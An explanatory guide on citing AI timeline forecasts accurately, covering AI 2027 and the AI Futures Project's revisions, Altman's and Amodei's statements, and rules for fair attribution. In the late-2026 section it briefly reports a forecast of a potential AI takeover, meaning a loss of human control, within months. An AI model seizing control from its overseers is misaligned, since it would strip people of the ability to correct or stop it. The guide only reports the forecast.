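"AI 2027 predicts superintelligence in December 2027" correctly describes one ending of the story, but not what the authors thought most likely. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published the same day as the story, gives separate forecasts for the superhuman coder. Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and the combined median of three professional forecasters they consulted was 2033. All of these forecasts assumed no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains. In each of them, a superhuman coder was more likely than not to arrive later than in the story.

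Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, expected faster progress, but his median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the story, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning a roughly one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

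The most likely single year is the mode, and it can come well before the median. Here is an invented forecast:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | |

This forecaster's mode is 2027, but they think there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive in another year or never. Their median is in 2029. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the top of their story explaining that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later.

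Individual events in such a story are even less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an August interview, Lifland recalled giving one detail about an AI's goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, since nobody can predict such goals exactly.

Much of the misreporting in January 2026 came from confusing the mode with the median. The Independent and other outlets compared the old mode, 2027, with the output of a new model. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on The Guardian's, gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, which makes the change look like seven years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved less than three years, from 2028 to December 2030. The outlets also attributed the default forecast on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings. The 2034 date presumably came from that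 forecast, so citing it as Kokotajlo's view would be a mistake.

### Every revision up to November 2026

When Kokotajlo and Lifland give dates for AGI, they mean what they now call top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These are their published medians:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
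|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July 2025 | No new figure | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | No new figure | A conversation with another forecaster |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the story, and early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
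| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New ways to estimate when AI will automate coding |
| November 2026 | 35 to 65% chance before 2028, for the group | The same | METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic |

Kokotajlo had made a much larger change before any of these. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022.

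Forecasters sometimes revise a date because their model has changed, rather than because something has happened in the world. In May 2025, after feedback, Lifland revised the results of his two models for the superhuman coder, one from 2027 to 2029 and the other from 2028 to 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then presented a new model, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Most of that change came from better modelling. For example, the old model had left out the fact that software research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. It also had a bug that moved one version's median by about nine months.

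The group also replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group loosened its definition of ASI from "every cognitive task" to "virtually all cognitive tasks". Anyone comparing a forecast made in 2025 with one made in 2026 needs to check that both are for the same milestone.

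In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also changed the conditions of their forecasts, announcing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they had not been clear about this before, and that some of them had assumed it while their published notes implied the opposite. Part of any difference between their April and August forecasts could therefore come from this change in conditions.

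The condition matters a lot for anyone who expects governments or companies to intervene. The middle of the November range for TED-AI before 2028 is 50%. A reader who sees a 40% chance of a deliberate slowdown, which would push TED-AI past 2027, would lower that 50% to 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

The November forecast depends heavily on the METR report, which Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest single reason for their change. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate of progress at Anthropic was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The speed-up that Lifland's group calculated from the report was also a surprise, since in August even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of one that large by November. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.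 Their title, which includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027", omits this caution, so it is a poor source for how confident they were.

The group also compares the pace of real events with the story's. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. By the group's own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research only 17% as much as the story had predicted. The group replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since exceeded what the story predicted. That is a fair point about demand for AI, but it doesn't answer the objection about research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives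 a better answer. It explains that the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the start of the story, so some of the shortfall was there from the beginning.

### Altman's "few thousand days"

On 23 September 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called *The Intelligence Age*. He wrote that it was possible "we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", and immediately added that "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there".

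If "a few thousand" days means 2,000, the period ends in March 2030. It ends in December 2032 if the phrase means 3,000, and in September 2035 if it means 4,000. About 800 of the days had passed by early December 2026, so a writer who repeats the phrase without its date moves the forecast more than two years later.

Altman made two statements with different levels of confidence. He called superintelligence within a few thousand days possible, without giving a probability, and he was confident that it would arrive eventually, without giving a date. "Altman is confident of superintelligence by 2032" joins the confidence from one to the date from the other. He also didn't define superintelligence in the essay. A fair version would be:

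> Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days" (roughly 2030 to 2032), but that it might take longer.

Altman's later statements describe goals. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", a phrase that Kokotajlo and colleagues quote in the introduction to their story. He gave no date for it. In October 2025 he set a date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. HotNews.ro reports that he called this an internal goal and said OpenAI might completely fail to reach it. Reporting this as "Altman now expects superintelligence by 2028" would change the milestone and present a goal as a forecast.

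OpenAI had published two similar statements the year before the essay. In May 2023, *Governance of Superintelligence*, by Altman and two colleagues, called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. In July, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* that superintelligence "seems far off now" but "could arrive this decade". They added that they were very uncertain about the speed of progress and had chosen to focus on superintelligence partly because it was a harder target than AGI.

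| Statement | Wording | Latest date it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "Conceivable" within ten years | May 2033 |
| July 2023 | "Could arrive this decade" | End of 2029, or 2030 on a strict count |
| September 2024 | "Possible" in a few thousand days | March 2030 to December 2032, or later |

The wording of the three statements doesn't support the conclusion that OpenAI brought its forecast forward and then pushed it back, though the dates alone might suggest it. The claims that superintelligence could arrive by 2029 and that it could arrive by 2033 are compatible, and none of the statements includes a probability that could have changed. They also have different authors.

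### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, usually forecasts something he calls "powerful AI". He defined it in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, and summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Before anyone reports his dates as dates for superintelligence, they need to compare the definitions:

| | "Powerful AI" (Amodei, 2024) | Superintelligence (Bostrom, 1998) |
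|---|---|---|
| Better than whom | A Nobel Prize winner | The best human brains |
| In which fields | Most relevant fields | Practically every field |
| By how much | Not stated | Much |
| Speed | 10 to 100 times human speed | No requirement |
| Number of copies | Millions | No requirement |

A single copy of powerful AI could fall short of Bostrom's definition in margin and breadth, because it could be slightly better than a Nobel laureate in most fields and worse than an ordinary professional in the rest.

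All the copies together might meet Google DeepMind's definition of ASI, which requires outperforming tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, or up to about 900,000 person-years of work. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do 10 million person-years of work in one year. That might be enough in the fields where the copies are strong, if they coordinate well, but the definition also requires superhuman ability in virtually all fields. So somebody could argue that Amodei's forecast amounts to a forecast of superintelligence, but they couldn't attribute that conclusion to him.

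Commentators have replaced Amodei's term "powerful AI" with both "AGI" and "superintelligence". The title of Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* uses "AGI". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" but shows the substitution, writing of Anthropic's commitment to "racing to superintelligence (here 'powerful AI')". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from November 2026, he writes that Amodei "admits" Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, although the passage he has just quoted from Amodei uses only "safe AI" and "unsafe AI". Citing that sentence as Amodei's admission would attribute Mowshowitz's word to Amodei.

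These forecasts also vary in confidence. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic cited that essay in advice to the US government, but wrote that it *expected* powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. It is therefore wrong to cite the 2024 essay for "Amodei predicted powerful AI by 2026", though "Anthropic expected it by early 2027" accurately describes the company's advice.

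Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, praised Anthropic for making a prediction at all but wished the prediction were more precise. Redwood gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Quotations of that figure also need its date, because it comes from late 2025, about a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

### Other forecasts from late 2026

Forecasts can go out of date quickly. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought his model was too confident, so he lowered its chance of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, assuming nobody slowed AI down. Less than three months later, he co-wrote a forecast that AI would replace the best human AI researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027. Either forecast can be quoted fairly with its date, but without dates they seem to come from two people who strongly disagree.

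Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also gave forecasts in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Christiano sees a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months. This forecast concerns a loss of human control rather than the arrival of superintelligence, and "potential" doesn't specify how likely he thinks it is. The wording is Mowshowitz's summary of a podcast, so anyone who wants to quote Christiano would need to listen to the recording.

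Mowshowitz is more sceptical than the AI Futures Project about 2027. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at a little under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. But he also thinks that anyone who gives superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance is making a clear mistake.

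He also describes an AI that can fully automate AI research as a form of superintelligence, whereas the AI Futures Project places it well before ASI. "Just under even odds of superintelligence in 2027" might pass as a summary of his forecast in his own terms, but it would be badly wrong in the group's. A summary that refers to a superhuman AI researcher instead avoids the problem.

Some sceptics forecast a different event. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by HotNews.ro in January, expected "enormous inertia" in the real world to delay complete social change. His forecast was about society, so rapid progress inside AI companies wouldn't prove him wrong.

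### How to mention a speaker's interests

Most people who forecast superintelligence have something to gain from being believed. Nine days after Altman's essay, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion from investors. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project wants a pause in frontier AI research. Alarming dates help its case. Authors benefit from forecasts that support the books they are promoting, such as an early date for a book about AI disaster or a late one for a book about AI hype.

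A speaker's interest in a forecast doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, but it is a reason to rely less on their word and more on their evidence. It should therefore lower confidence in Altman's "few thousand days", for which he gave little argument, more than in the AI Futures Project's model, which anyone can rerun with their own assumptions.

It also helps to check whether a forecast serves the forecaster's interests. The AI Futures Project published later dates throughout the second half of 2025, although they weakened its case for urgency. It would have had no reason to do this if it chose its dates to alarm people. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the goal of the group's plan for a pause was careful analysis, not persuasion. The later dates support his statement, which wouldn't be enough on its own.

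In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and some readers took his essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. A company can gain from seeming close to a powerful technology, but a chief executive who warns that AI companies aren't fully in control of it might also put investors off. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the marketing theory but takes Amodei at his word, because he can look for weaknesses in the proposal without doubting Amodei's sincerity.

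In a citation, one neutral clause is usually enough:

- Fair: "Altman, whose company was raising money at the time, wrote that superintelligence was possible within a few thousand days."
- Unfair: "Altman claimed that superintelligence was close, but he was raising money."

The "but" in the second sentence makes the fundraising read as a rebuttal of the forecast. A writer who mentions the interests of people who forecast early dates should also mention those of people who forecast late ones.

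### A bad citation and a good one

This sentence could easily have appeared in a newspaper in November 2026:

> The AI 2027 team says superintelligence will arrive next year.

Nearly every part of it has a fault:

| Words | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The AI 2027 team" | The authors of the story and of the November forecast overlap but aren't the same. Halstead, for example, didn't write the story. |
| "says" | There is no date, and the group published several different forecasts in 2026. |
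| "superintelligence" | The forecast was for a superhuman AI researcher and for TED-AI. By the group's definitions, neither is ASI. |
| "will arrive" | This turns a probability into a certainty. |
| "next year" | The meaning changes when somebody reads the article in 2027. |
| Nothing about a slowdown | The forecast applies only if there isn't a substantial deliberate one. |

A better version needs four sentences:

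On 10 November 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In April, Lifland had put even odds on a similar AI arriving by about mid-2033, and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had put even odds on one by about mid-2029. The group advocates a pause in frontier AI development.

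| Sentence | What it gives the reader |
|---|---|
| First | The date, the authors, the probability, the deadline and a description of the milestone in place of a disputed label |
| Second | The condition, in nearly the same words as the authors used |
| Third | The size of the revision, with each person's earlier forecast kept separate |
| Fourth | The group's interest, stated as a fact and not as an objection |

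A writer with room for only one sentence should keep the first and add "if nobody deliberately slows development". The AI Futures Project aims to update its forecasts every quarter, so it's worth checking for a newer forecast just before publication.
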